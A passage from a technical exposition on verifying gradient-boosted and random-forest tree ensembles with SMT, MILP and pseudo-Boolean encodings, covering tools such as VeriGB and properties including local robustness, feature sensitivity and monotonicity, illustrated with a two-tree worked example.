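(x < 2 and w₁ = 1) or (x ≥ 2 and [(y < 5 and w₁ = −2) or (y ≥ 5 and w₁ = 1)])

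This contains each split twice, so the tree of depth 8 needs 510 comparisons. The if-then-else form contains each split once and needs 255. All these forms use the same distinct comparisons, so they differ in length but not in the number of cells the solver has to consider.

### Why a solver can always decide the formula

These formulas belong to quantifier-free linear real arithmetic (QF_LRA). In linear real arithmetic, a formula can add real variables, multiply them by constants and compare the results. Tree ensembles fit because, as Kumar notes, each split compares one feature with a constant and each leaf contributes a constant to the sum. "Quantifier-free" means that the formula does not contain "for all" or "there exists". The search for a counterexample needs neither, because the input is a set of variables that the solver finds values for.

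Such formulas are decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer. A formula has finitely many comparisons, and for each assignment of true or false to them, standard algorithms can check whether the resulting linear conditions have a solution. For a large ensemble, though, trying every assignment could take too long to be practical.

The formula can also include any other linear conditions, including ones that link features, such as x + y < 6 or "if y is below 5, then x is above 1". Devos and colleagues used such conditions to define a distance for images of handwritten digits, where no pixel may change by more than 75 and the changes must total less than 3,000. A product of two features would fall outside the linear fragment. Whole-number features need an extra condition, because otherwise a solver could pick an impossible pixel value, such as 3.5 between the thresholds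 3.2 and 3.8. Einziger and colleagues add this condition, and the formula remains decidable.

Specialised tools often accept far fewer kinds of constraint than general solvers do. Veritas, a search tool built for tree ensembles, accepts only an interval for each feature. To use it in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues had to turn their other constraints into extra trees, but Veritas then ran far faster than general solvers on most of their problems.

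### How Boolean search and simplex checks alternate

As the first section described, a SAT solver proposes truth values and an arithmetic procedure accepts or rejects them. Monniaux (2009), in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, says the arithmetic procedure is based on simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Most solvers use the version from Dutertre and de Moura's *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006). *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* describes this version as the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3, which both Kumar and Einziger and colleagues use.

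This version first names every sum in the formula and stores the resulting equations in a fixed table. All remaining comparisons are then bounds on single variables. A tree ensemble in path form needs almost no rewriting, since x < 2 and w₁ = 1 are already bounds (an equation counts as a lower and an upper bound). If the query concerns one input and adds no sums, the table has a single row, f = w₁ + w₂.

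The arithmetic procedure has four operations:

- **Assert** records a new bound when the SAT solver makes a comparison true or false.
- **Propagate** looks for comparisons that follow from the recorded bounds. Once x < 2 is on record, x < 3 follows at almost no cost, so this step does the work of the ordering chain in the MILP.
- **Check** runs simplex to find values that satisfy the table and all the bounds. If there are none, it returns a set of bounds that contradict each other.
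- **Backtrack** restores earlier bounds. It is cheap because the table stays the same.

The claim that every input with x below 2 or at least 3 gets class 1 shows how they work together. The formula contains the five implications, the sum, the condition "x < 2 or x ≥ 3" and the negated conclusion f < 0. One possible run is:

1. The SAT solver tentatively sets x < 2 to true. Propagation adds x < 3, and the implications give w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5.
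2. The check computes f = 1.5, which is too high. Lowering f would require lowering w₁ or w₂, but both are at their lower bounds. The check therefore returns the conflict between w₁ ≥ 1, w₂ ≥ 0.5 and f < 0.
3. The SAT solver adds a clause that excludes this combination. Now x must be at least 2, and therefore at least 3, which gives w₂ = 3. The solver tentatively sets y < 5 to true, so w₁ = −2.
4. The check computes f = 1 and returns the conflict between w₁ ≥ −2, w₂ ≥ 3 and f < 0.
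5. Only y ≥ 5 remains, which gives w₁ = 1. Since w₁ ≥ 1 implies w₁ ≥ −2, the clause from step 4 already excludes this case. The solver reports that there is no solution.

Two checks were enough for three leaf combinations because the conflicts consist of bounds instead of particular leaves. The conflict in step 4 excludes every leaf of tree 1 with a value of −2 or more, and all of the tree's leaves meet that condition. Shorter conflicts exclude more cases, and Dutertre and de Moura's procedure returns minimal ones, in which every bound is needed for the contradiction. They saw dramatic improvements from minimal conflicts when they compared two of their earlier solvers with a predecessor that did not produce them.

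The path formula can be slow to expose conflicts in ensembles larger than this example. Simplex can't reject a partial choice of leaves while any tree's output is unbounded, because it can satisfy f < 0 by making that tree's w hugely negative. With 100 trees, a conflict over the score would therefore appear only after the solver has chosen a leaf in all 100. Adding the range of each tree's leaf values, such as −2 ≤ w₁ ≤ 1, lets simplex reject a partial choice early if the remaining trees can't bring the score below 0. These ranges exclude no real input, but the formula published by Einziger and colleagues doesn't include them.

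Exact arithmetic can also slow the solver. Monniaux notes that SMT solvers run simplex on exact fractions, which works well for inequalities with few terms and small coefficients but is slow for denser ones. The sum over a large ensemble has one term per tree, and its leaf values are typically fractions with many digits. Chandra and colleagues recommend MILP over SMT for their glitch search.

### VeriGB: the first SMT verifier for boosted trees

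Einziger and colleagues built the path encoding into a tool called VeriGB. Given an input, VeriGB searches for a nearby one that receives a different class or, when the model predicts a number, an output that differs by more than a chosen amount. Kantchelian and colleagues had already answered the same question with a MILP that finds the smallest change that flips a prediction, although Einziger and colleagues present VeriGB as the first to verify the robustness of gradient-boosted models.

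With several classes, the model has one sum of trees per class, and the formula needs a variable for the index of the highest sum. Einziger and colleagues define it with conditions of the form "the index is j exactly when sum j exceeds the other sums". Their printed formula joins these conditions with "or", which allows a wrong index when there are three or more classes. A reimplementation should join them with "and" and not compare a sum with itself.

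VeriGB's parallel mode avoids the index. If the original input has class a, the tool starts a separate search for each other class q, looking for a nearby input where the sum for q exceeds the sum for a. The model is robust at that input if every search fails, and one success stops the others. Each search involves the trees of only two classes, so a traffic-sign model with 43 classes needs 42 searches, each involving less than a twentieth of the trees.

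Before calling the solver, VeriGB also removes every leaf that no allowed input can reach. Suppose the input is x = 2.5, y = 4 in the two-tree example and each feature may change by up to 0.6. Then y stays below 5, so the third leaf of tree 1 is unreachable. If each feature may change by only 0.4, x also stays between 2 and 3, which leaves one leaf in each tree and a score of −1.5 for every allowed input. Each split tests one feature, so VeriGB can find unreachable leaves without a solver by comparing thresholds with intervals. If the limit applies to the sum of all changes instead, VeriGB adds up the changes that a path requires and removes the leaf if they exceed the limit.

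Einziger and colleagues tested VeriGB with Z3 and a limit of ten minutes per input. On models of house prices, they let six area measurements change by up to 160 square feet and checked whether the predicted price could move by more than $100,000. No queries timed out for models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% timed out for models with 500. The next table shows results for MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The experiment used 200 training images and let each pixel change by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

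| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The most accurate model has the smallest share of images proved robust, but it may not be the least robust, because 60% of its queries were undecided. It could be robust on anywhere from 15% to 75% of the images. Five models with accuracies between 95.6% and 95.8% and at most 3% timeouts allow a fairer comparison, and among them the shallower ones were clearly more robust. VeriGB proved robustness for 53% of the images with 100 trees of depth 4, but only for 27.5% with 18 trees of depth 20.

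On 860 images of traffic signs, only 1% of the queries timed out even for large models, and between 78% and 88% of the images were robust. High confidence in a prediction did not mean that it was robust. In one MNIST counterexample, the model classified an image as a 1 with 95% confidence, then as a 7 with 90% confidence after barely visible changes.

### Pruning and splitting for any question

VeriGB prunes branches based on a given input and a maximum distance. Devos and colleagues extended the idea to any question that an SMT formula can express. If the question concerns men aged 32 or older, for example, no relevant input goes left at a split on "age < 23", so the encoding can omit the left branch. To test a branch, the method checks whether the conditions on the path to it, the question and any background rules can all be true together. This check leaves out the rest of the ensemble,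 so it is usually far easier than the full problem.

If a question constrains the input only loosely, most leaves may stay reachable. The method then splits the input space at one of the ensemble's own thresholds, choosing the one that makes the most leaves unreachable across the two halves. In the two-tree example, splitting at x < 2 removes three leaves from the left half and one from the right, while x < 3 removes three in total and y < 5 removes two. The method therefore splits at x < 2, which leaves one leaf per tree on the left and two per tree on the right.

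The full algorithm is a loop:

1. Remove the unreachable branches in the current region.
2. Run the SMT solver on what remains, with a time limit.
3. If time runs out, split the region in two and repeat the process for each half.

The halves are independent, so different machines can work on them. A solution in any region also solves the original question, which has no solution if none of the regions do. In the worst case, the regions of a one-input question shrink to single cells, where only one leaf of each tree is reachable.

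Stopping early still gives partial results. The property holds in every region already shown to have no solution. Repeated timeouts identify the difficult regions, which an expert may recognise as impossible and exclude by adding a rule. For a model of football matches, such a rule could be that players don't take penalties with their hands.

Devos and colleagues measured the effect of both steps on two sets of 50 tasks. In the first set, they looked for a slightly altered MNIST image that the model assigns to a chosen wrong digit. Pruning removed about 80% of the roughly 5,000 leaves, and the solver handled the rest easily without splitting. In the second set, the model predicted a YouTube video's view count from the words in its title and description. The solver looked for a set of words where adding one word changes the prediction a hundredfold. This search allowed almost any combination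 of words, and only pruning and splitting together eliminated all the timeouts.

### The pseudo-Boolean encoding

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) uses pseudo-Boolean constraints to check whether changing selected features can flip the class by a clear margin. As in the MILP for feature sensitivity, one input must have a raw score of at least δ and the other at most −δ. For a probability margin g, δ = ln((0.5 + g)/(0.5 − g)), so δ is about 0.62 when g = 0.15.

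The next table gives the encoding for the two-tree example when only y may change. The threshold variables p₂, p₃ and q₅ and the leaf variables l₁ to l₅ mean the same as in the MILP. The new variables r₁ and r₂ record whether the input visits the roots of trees 1 and 2, and n records whether it visits the lower split of tree 1. Primed variables belong to the second input.

| Constraint | In the example |
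|---|---|
| Threshold order | p₂ implies p₃ |
| Features that stay the same | p₂ = p₂′, p₃ = p₃′ |
| Every root visited | r₁ = 1, r₂ = 1 |
| Path through tree 1 | r₁ and p₂ imply l₁; r₁ and not p₂ imply n; n and q₅ imply l₂; n and not q₅ imply l₃ |
| Path through tree 2 | r₂ and p₃ imply l₄; r₂ and not p₃ imply l₅ |
| One leaf per tree | l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1, l₄ + l₅ = 1 |
| Score of the first input | 20l₁ − 40l₂ + 20l₃ + 10l₄ + 60l₅ ≥ 12 |
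| Score of the second input | 20l₁′ − 40l₂′ + 20l₃′ + 10l₄′ + 60l₅′ ≤ −12 |

The second input also has its own copy of the order, root, path and one-leaf constraints. Each implication is a linear inequality; for example, "n and q₅ imply l₂" means l₂ ≥ n + q₅ − 1. The real features x and y no longer appear.

The path constraints start at the root and mark one child of each visited node, so they always set the correct leaf variable to 1. They don't set the other leaf variables to 0, so the encoding also needs the one-leaf constraint. Ahmad and colleagues call this constraint optional and say it helps the solver, but without it the solver could mark extra leaves and add their values to the score. At x = 2.5, y = 4, the true score is −1.5, but marking l₅ as well would raise it to 1.5. As with a missing ordering chain, a reported pair of inputs might then not be a real counterexample.

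The scores need whole-number coefficients, so the encoding multiplies every leaf value by a precision factor α and rounds the result. Ahmad and colleagues set α to ten times the number of trees in their main experiments, which gives 20 here. The leaf values 1, −2, 0.5 and 3 become 20, −40, 10 and 60, and δ becomes 12.4, rounded to 12. Most leaf values in a trained model do not scale to whole numbers, but the encoding rounds in the direction that keeps every "no solution" result valid.

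### Arithmetic only in the final sum

Ahmad and colleagues expected this form to beat a general SMT encoding because the problem involves little arithmetic. Choosing the leaves is purely logical, and arithmetic is needed only to add up their values. This step resembles the knapsack problem, where one picks items whose total weight must satisfy a limit. A general SMT solver combines Boolean search with simplex and may not exploit this structure.

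In the example, only l₂′ has a negative coefficient in the second input's score constraint. If l₂′ were 0, the sum could not fall below 0, so l₂′ must be 1. If l₅′ were 1, the sum would be at least 60 − 40 = 20, so l₅′ must be 0. The path and one-leaf constraints then fix the second input's cell, with x from 2 up to 3 and y below 5. The first input has the same x, so l₄ = 1 and l₅ = 0. Its score can reach 12 only if l₂ is 0, so y must be at least 5. The solver has found the pair (x, y) = (2.5, 6) and (2.5, 4) without making a tentative choice. In the path formula without ranges for w₁ and w₂, the condition on the score would have had no effect until the solver had fixed a leaf in both trees.

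In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, the pseudo-Boolean encoding was about ten times as fast as an SMT encoding of the same question. Both encodings ran on Z3, so the gain seems to come from how the constraints were written rather than from a specialised solver. A dedicated pseudo-Boolean solver performed about as well as Z3, so they kept Z3. They still expect dedicated solvers to do best eventually, but that trial gives no evidence for it.

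### Forests that vote

Random forests in their original form need even less arithmetic, because each tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) turns each tree into a Boolean function that is true when the input reaches any leaf of a given class. A majority gate, which is true when more than half of its inputs are true, combines the trees. Adding clauses that encode the order of the thresholds lets a plain SAT solver analyse the result.

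In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) developed a SAT encoding of this kind, with separate groups of clauses for threshold order, vote counting and the winning class. His tool checked local robustness for 10,500 MNIST images, which he reports that VoTE, the enumeration tool of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, could not do.

Ahmad and colleagues leave voting forests to future work, but the two-class case fits their constraints easily. Votes are whole numbers, so the condition that more than half of the trees reach a class 1 leaf is a pseudo-Boolean constraint without scaling or rounding. Some widely used software, including scikit-learn, averages the trees' outputs instead of counting votes, so those forests still need the scaled sum.

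## Robustness and feature sensitivity: conditions on one or two inputs

Local robustness involves one free input near a given data point, so it needs only one copy of the encoded trees. Global robustness and feature sensitivity involve two free inputs, so they need two copies.

### One free input near a given one

A classifier is locally robust at an input a, with radius ε, if it assigns every input within distance ε of a the same class as a. The features and class of a are known constants. The solver searches for a counterexample using the encoded trees, the bounds a_j − ε ≤ x_j ≤ a_j + ε for each feature j, and the condition that the raw score has the opposite sign from the score at a. For a model that predicts a number, the solver can minimise and maximise the output over the same box and compare both results with the output at a.

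Chen and colleagues separate a decision problem from an optimisation problem. The decision problem is to determine whether any input within a fixed radius ε receives another class. The optimisation problem is to find r*, the size of the smallest change that flips the class.

In the two-tree example, the input (1.5, 4) scores 1.5 and gets class 1. The only cell with class 0 has x from 2 up to 3 and y below 5. Since y is already low enough, only x has to change, rising by 0.5 to 2, so r* is 0.5. The answer to the decision question is no for ε = 0.4 and yes for ε = 0.6. At ε = 0.5, the answer depends on whether changes of exactly ε are allowed. Einziger and colleagues define robustness with changes strictly smaller than ε, but their formula also allows changes equal to ε, so at ε = 0.5 this input would satisfy the definition but fail the check.

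Binary search with yes-or-no queries can also locate r*. Each answer halves the range in which r* can lie, so the ten steps that Chen and colleagues use would narrow a range of length 1 to about 0.001. For a tree ensemble, the search can be exact. If distance means the largest change to any feature, the distance from a to any cell that does not contain it equals the gap between some feature of a and one of that feature's thresholds. One can sort these gaps and test radii between neighbouring ones. Kumar's earthquake model has at most 2,280 thresholds, so 12 queries would be enough.

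The decision question is suitable when the tolerance is known, such as a sensor's measurement error, and it lets the encoding drop every leaf outside the radius. The optimisation question needs no choice of ε, and its results can be compared across inputs and models.

A counterexample found by an attack gives only an upper bound on r*, which can be far above the true value. Chen and colleagues measured an average r* of 0.057 over 500 images for boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attack that works only by evaluating the model found changes averaging 0.152, overestimating the model's robustness almost threefold. The LP relaxation gave a lower bound of only 0.016.

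Local robustness constrains a model's predictions only within the given radius of an input. Even if a model were robust at every image that Einziger and colleagues tested, the result would cover only the neighbourhoods of those images.

Chen and colleagues point out that their method accepts any box around a, including one in which a single feature varies freely and the others keep their values in a. If no input in that box changes class, the feature is unimportant for this prediction. At (1.5, 4), y is unimportant because every input with x = 1.5 scores 1.5, but changing x alone can change the class. Chen and colleagues also mapped how far each pixel in images of digits would have to change on its own to alter the prediction. Some pixels had to change much less in an ordinarily trained model than in one trained for robustness.

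### Distances in a MILP objective

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest change directly, by making the distance the objective of the MILP. They use four distances:

- **L0** is the number of features that change.
- **L1** is the sum of the absolute changes.
- **L2** is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- **L∞** (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single feature.

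From (1.5, 4), only x has to change, so L0 is 1 and L1, L2 and L∞ are all 0.5. From (1.5, 6), x has to rise by 0.5 and y has to fall by just over 1, so L0 is 2, L1 is about 1.5, L2 is about 1.12 and L∞ is about 1.

These distances become linear because an optimal solution changes each feature only as far as the nearest edge of its new interval. For x = 1.5, the cost is 0 if x stays below 2, 0.5 if it moves to the interval from 2 to 3, and 1.5 if it moves to 3 or above. These three numbers are constants, and the threshold variables select one of them:

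cost of x = 1.5 − 0.5p₂ − p₃

When both variables are 1, the cost is 0. When only p₃ is 1, it is 0.5. In general, suppose a feature has thresholds τ₁ to τ_K, and let c₀ to c_K be the costs of its intervals from left to right. Its cost is then

c_K + (c₀ − c₁)p₁ + (c₁ − c₂)p₂ + … + (c_{K−1} − c_K)p_K

Because of the ordering chain, all the variables after the first 1 are also 1. If the 1s begin at p_{i+1}, the terms from there on add up to c_i − c_K, which leaves c_i. For the starting point (1.5, 4), the objectives are:

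| Distance | What the solver minimises | Value at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | (1 − p₂) + (1 − q₅) | 1 |
| L1 | (1.5 − 0.5p₂ − p₃) + (1 − q₅) | 0.5 |
| L2, squared | (2.25 − 0.25p₂ − 2p₃) + (1 − q₅) | 0.25 |
| L∞ | b, where 1.5 − 0.5p₂ − p₃ ≤ b and 1 − q₅ ≤ b | 0.5 |

In every row, the optimum is p₂ = 0, p₃ = 1, q₅ = 1, which is the cell with class 0. L∞ needs one extra continuous variable, b, because the distance is a maximum rather than a sum. L2 causes no difficulty, since the squares are part of the constants and minimising the squared distance selects the same input as minimising the distance. An SMT formula that uses a real-valued x to compute the L2 distance is no longer in linear arithmetic, because it contains x².

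When a feature has to fall below a threshold, no smallest change exists. From (1.5, 6), y = 5 is not low enough, but any value below 5 is. Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001 to such costs, which is about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. The paper's general equations for the weights contain an indexing error that gives a cost of zero to the interval just below the one containing the starting value. The paper's worked example has the right weights, and a reimplementation can avoid the error by deriving the weights from the interval costs.

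An attacker may also find some features harder to change than others. For example, the wording of an email may be easy to change and the server that sends it hard to change. Multiplying each feature's term in the objective by a weight accounts for this difference. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the same program can minimise any linear objective. If the solver reports that the program has no solution, no permitted change of any size flips the class. For yes-or-no features, L1 and squared L2 both reduce to L0, while L∞ can't distinguish between changes because they all have size 1.

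Whether retraining appears to make a model more robust can depend on the distance used. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained boosted trees on images in which up to 28 of the 784 pixels had been altered to mislead the model. Changing the retrained model's prediction then seemed to require altering more pixels than for any other model they tested, but smaller changes than before were enough under L1, L2 and L∞. These losses are certain because the solver found actual images that show them. The gain is less certain because the solver did not finish on the retrained model, so images with fewer altered pixels may exist.

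The same experiment compared tree ensembles with other kinds of model on 100 images that all of them classified correctly. The tree ensembles were about as accurate as the best of the others, but smaller changes were enough to make them misclassify images under all four distances. Attacks found the changes for the neural network and one kernel method, and may have missed smaller ones, which would make those models look more robust than they are. But the smallest changes were known exactly for the linear models and an ensemble of linear classifiers, and the tree ensembles were less robust than these too.

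### Two free inputs and global robustness

Global robustness requires the same stability around every possible input, including those that no dataset contains. Without further conditions, a classifier that predicts both classes can't have this property if its features are continuous. If input a has class 1 and input b has class 0, a path from a to b can be divided into steps so short that no feature changes by more than ε. The class must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample. In the two-tree model, x = 1.999 and x = 2 with y = 4 are such a pair. The argument requires every point on the path to be a valid input, so it doesn't apply to whole-number features when ε is below 1.

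Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, avoid the problem with a confidence threshold κ, following a definition that Athavale and colleagues introduced for neural networks. The model's confidence is the probability of the class it predicts. The model is globally robust if, for any two inputs x and x′ that differ by at most ε_j in each feature j, a confidence above κ at x implies that x′ gets the same class. For boosted trees, a counterexample then satisfies one of these conditions:

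- f > ln(κ/(1 − κ)) and f′ < 0
- f < −ln(κ/(1 − κ)) and f′ > 0

Here f and f′ are the raw scores of x and x′. For κ = 0.9, the logarithm is about 2.2.

The threshold makes it possible for a model to satisfy the property, but not likely. A neural network's confidence usually changes continuously, so it has to drop to 50% before the class changes, whereas a tree ensemble's confidence jumps. At x = 2 and y = 4, the two-tree model goes from 82% confidence in class 1 to 82% confidence in class 0. Even the point (3, 5), where the model is 98% confident in class 1, has the neighbour (2.99, 4.99) in class 0. The model therefore fails for every ε above 0 until κ reaches about 0.98, and beyond that it passes only because no prediction is confident enough to count. An ensemble with many small leaf values can do better if low-confidence cells separate its confident regions from the other class.

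Zhao and colleagues also define a fairness version, in which a confident prediction must not change when at least one sensitive feature, such as gender, differs and each ordinary feature j differs by at most ε_j. Dropping the confidence threshold κ would again make the condition too strict, because even a model that ignores gender could violate it. Suppose two close inputs a and b have the same gender but different classes. Changing the gender in b gives an input b′, whose class must differ from that of a or b, so b′ forms a counterexample with that input.

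In a MILP, these conditions require the feature values as continuous variables linked to the threshold variables. The costs in the previous table were constants because one input was known, but here both inputs can vary within their intervals, so the solver has to compare x_j with x′_j directly. An SMT formula already contains the feature values and needs only the two inequalities −ε_j ≤ x_j − x′_j ≤ ε_j.

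### Feature sensitivity and its confidence gap

Feature sensitivity does not use a tolerance. Ahmad and colleagues call a model sensitive to a set of features F if it assigns different classes to some pair of inputs that agree exactly on every feature outside F. For example, Varshney and colleagues examined a diabetes model that assigns different classes to two patient records that differ only in blood pressure, 70 versus 79. Other authors have called the same property causal discrimination or a failure of fairness, but Ahmad and colleagues avoid those names because fairness has many competing definitions.

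If F contains every feature, the model is sensitive to F whenever it assigns inputs to both classes. If F contains one feature, the model is sensitive to F even if changing that feature can change the class of only a single borderline input. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that recommends television shows. Changing one feature from 14 to 17 moves the raw score from −1.1 to 0.7, which raises the probability from 25% to 67%. Changing another from 6 to 8 moves the score from 10.1 to −9.9, from near certainty in one class to near certainty in the other. Both features count as sensitive, but the second result is far more alarming.

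For this reason they require the probability gap g that appeared in the pseudo-Boolean encoding, with one input at 0.5 + g or above and the other at 0.5 − g or below. The formula for δ follows from these two conditions. Write q for 0.5 + g. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and it is at least q exactly when

e^(−f) ≤ (1 − q)/q, or f ≥ ln(q/(1 − q))

The logarithm on the right is δ. Replacing g by −g inverts the fraction and reverses the sign of its logarithm, so the condition on the other input is f′ ≤ −δ. A gap of 0.4 gives a δ of 2.2, and a gap of 0.49 gives 4.6. The first television pair meets the condition at a gap of 0.15, where δ is 0.62, but not at 0.2, where δ is 0.85.

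Both inputs must be classified confidently, with one scoring at least δ and the other at most −δ. In the two-tree model, scores of 4 and −1.5 fail the test for δ = 2 although they are 5.5 apart, while scores of 2 and −2 would pass. The κ condition for global robustness is weaker because it applies to only one of the two inputs. When the gap δ is 0, the conditions become f ≥ 0 and f′ ≤ 0, and two inputs that both score 0 satisfy them even though they have the same class. The second inequality must therefore be strict (f′ < 0) to ensure a change of class.

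The constraints are the same as in the two-copy program described earlier. They consist of two copies of the tree variables, equal threshold variables for every feature outside F, and the conditions f ≥ δ and f′ ≤ −δ. The earlier examples let only y vary. If only x varies instead, so that F = {x}, the only equality in the two-tree model is q₅ = q₅′.

With δ = 0.62, the second input must lie in the cell with class 0, so q₅′ is 1 and y is below 5 for both inputs. The first input can have x below 2, with a score of 1.5, or x of at least 3, with a score of 1. With δ = 1.2, the first input must have x below 2. With δ above 1.5, no such pair exists, so changing x never flips the class by that margin, whatever the value of y.

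The second copy adds independent threshold variables only for the features in F, because each equality lets the solver replace two threshold variables with one. With 30 features, 20 thresholds on each and one feature in F, the program has 620 independent threshold variables instead of 1,200. The number of leaf variables still doubles. The larger disadvantage is losing simplifications that local robustness allows, which Varshney and colleagues note depend on knowing one of the inputs. With two free inputs, the encoding can't discard leaves for being too far from a given point.

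### Why equal threshold variables are enough

The definition of sensitivity requires x_j = x′_j for every feature j outside F, but the constraints only make the threshold variables of those features equal. These variables record only the interval that contains a value. When only y may change, the solver therefore accepts the cells containing a pair of points such as (0.5, 4) and (1.5, 6), but this causes no false counterexamples.

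Any solution can be turned into two real inputs that meet the definition. For each feature j outside F, all of the threshold variables on j agree between the two copies, so both inputs have feature j in the same interval and can be given the same value from it. For each feature in F, each input can be given any value from its own interval. These choices don't change the result of any comparison in the trees, so neither input's path through any tree changes, and both scores stay the same.

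Conversely, if x_j = x′_j, every comparison on j gives the same result for both inputs. Their threshold variables are then equal, so the constraints allow every genuine pair. In the example above, both inputs can take x = 1, giving (1, 4) and (1, 6).

The proof requires that we can choose v freely. Each interval must contain at least one permitted value, which may not be true for whole-number features. A rule that links features can also restrict the choice. Suppose every valid input satisfies x + y = 6. Then y can't change unless x does, so no sensitive pair for y can exist. Yet (1.5, 4.5) and (0.5, 5.5) both obey the rule, have the same threshold variables for x and lie on opposite sides of the threshold on y. With such a rule, the program needs continuous variables for x and x′ and the explicit equation x = x′.

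### More than two classes

With C classes, the statement "class A wins" consists of C − 1 raw-score comparisons that must all hold. "Class A does not win" is easier to satisfy because one rival with a higher score is enough.

Checking local robustness requires only the easier statement, so the solver can check one rival at a time, as in VeriGB's parallel mode. Chen and colleagues treat each of these searches as a two-class problem by reversing the sign of one class's leaf values and summing the trees of both classes. The smallest change found over all rivals is r*. The search for a single rival Q may return an input where Q beats the original class A but the model predicts a third class, for example when the scores of A, Q and the third class are 1, 1.2 and 3. To find the smallest change that makes the model predict Q, the program must also require Q to beat every other class.

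Sensitivity requires the harder condition for both inputs. Varshney and colleagues, who describe their tool as the first to check sensitivity for more than two classes, name a class A for the first input and a different class B for the second. As described earlier, each named class's raw score must exceed every other class's by at least ln g, which takes 2(C − 1) comparisons for C classes.

Suppose there are three classes and g = 2, so the required lead is 0.69:

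| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second input | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

In the first input, A leads B by 1.0 and C by 1.5. In the second, B leads A by 1.1 and C by 0.9. All four comparisons hold, so this is a counterexample. Adding the two comparisons between A and B gives the multiclass form of the short sum that speeds up the two-class program:

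(f_A − f_A′) + (f_B′ − f_B) ≥ 2 ln g

In the example, the left side is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 and the right side is 1.39. The inequality includes only the trees of classes A and B, and leaves that no permitted change can affect cancel out as before. The solver also maximises the sum on the left, but must check the comparisons with the other classes separately.

With two classes, g is an amount added to 0.5, but in the multiclass definition it is a ratio of probabilities. A two-class gap of 0.15 means probabilities of 65% and 35%, a ratio of about 1.86, whose logarithm is the same δ of 0.62. The multiclass definition allows any g of at least 0, but only values of 1 or more require the named class to have the highest score. With g = 0.5, a class could be half as probable as its rival and still satisfy the condition, so the "counterexample" might not involve any change of class.

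Each query also covers only one pair of classes, A and B. Their order doesn't matter, because swapping the two inputs swaps A and B. Proving that a feature never changes the class therefore takes one query per pair, which is 45 queries for ten digits and 903 for the 43 traffic signs in the VeriGB experiments.

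## Monotonicity: an ordering condition on two inputs

Feature sensitivity treats a rise and a fall in a feature alike. Often only one direction is a problem. A lender expects income to affect a credit score, for example, but a higher income should not lower it. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a documentation page of a widely used gradient-boosting library, defines the property for a feature j as

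f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x_j ≤ x′_j and the inputs agree in every other feature

This makes f increasing in feature j. For a decreasing feature, the inequality between the scores is reversed. "Increasing" here allows the score to stay the same, because a tree ensemble's output is constant within each cell.

A counterexample is a pair of inputs that meets three conditions:

- x_i = x′_i for every feature i other than j
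- x_j < x′_j
- f(x) > f(x′)

The solver receives these conditions along with two copies of the encoded trees, as for feature sensitivity. If the requirement covers several increasing features, checking them one at a time is enough, provided the intermediate points are valid inputs. Any joint increase can be split into steps that each raise one feature, and if no step lowers the score, neither does the whole change.

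### Ordering two inputs with threshold variables

An SMT formula can contain x_j < x′_j as it stands. A MILP or pseudo-Boolean program without feature values can express the order through its threshold variables. If the higher value lies below a threshold, the lower value does too. For every threshold k on feature j, this gives

p′_k ≤ p_k

where p belongs to the lower input and p′ to the higher one.

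These inequalities are also sufficient. They force p′_k to 0 wherever p_k is 0, so the higher input has passed every threshold that the lower one has passed. Its interval is therefore the same or further right. If it is further right, any values from the two intervals satisfy x_j < x′_j. If it is the same, both inputs reach the same leaves and have equal scores, which contradicts f(x) > f(x′). The condition on the scores therefore makes the order strict, so the program needs no strict inequality between feature values.

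A MILP can also avoid the strict inequality between the scores by maximising f(x) − f(x′). The maximum is the largest drop in score that raising the feature can cause. It is never negative, because the two inputs may be identical. If it is 0, the score is proven to be increasing. Leaves whose paths don't test feature j cancel out of the difference, as they do in the sensitivity program.

### The two-tree example

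To check whether the score increases with x, the program uses the order inequalities p₂′ ≤ p₂ and p₃′ ≤ p₃ and the equation q₅ = q₅′. The largest drop is 3, with these values:

| | p₂ | p₃ | q₅ | Example | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower input | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1.5, 4) | 1.5 |
| Higher input | 0 | 1 | 1 | (2.5, 4) | −1.5 |

So the property fails for y below 5. Setting q₅ to 0 restricts the search to y of at least 5, where the scores over the three intervals of x are 1.5, 1.5 and 4. The largest drop is then 0, which proves the property for that half of the plane. Without the order inequalities, the solver could return (3.5, 6) as the first input and (1.5, 6) as the second. The score drops from 4 to 1.5, but x also decreases, so the pair does not violate monotonicity.

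The score never decreases as y increases. When y reaches 5, the score stays at 1.5 for x below 2, rises from −1.5 to 1.5 for x from 2 up to 3, and rises from 1 to 4 for larger x.

### Monotone scores and monotone classes

Chandra and colleagues define monotonicity for the predicted class instead of the score, so raising the feature must never change the class from 1 to 0. A counterexample must then have f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x′) < 0. The resulting query is the sensitivity query for a single feature with the order inequalities added.

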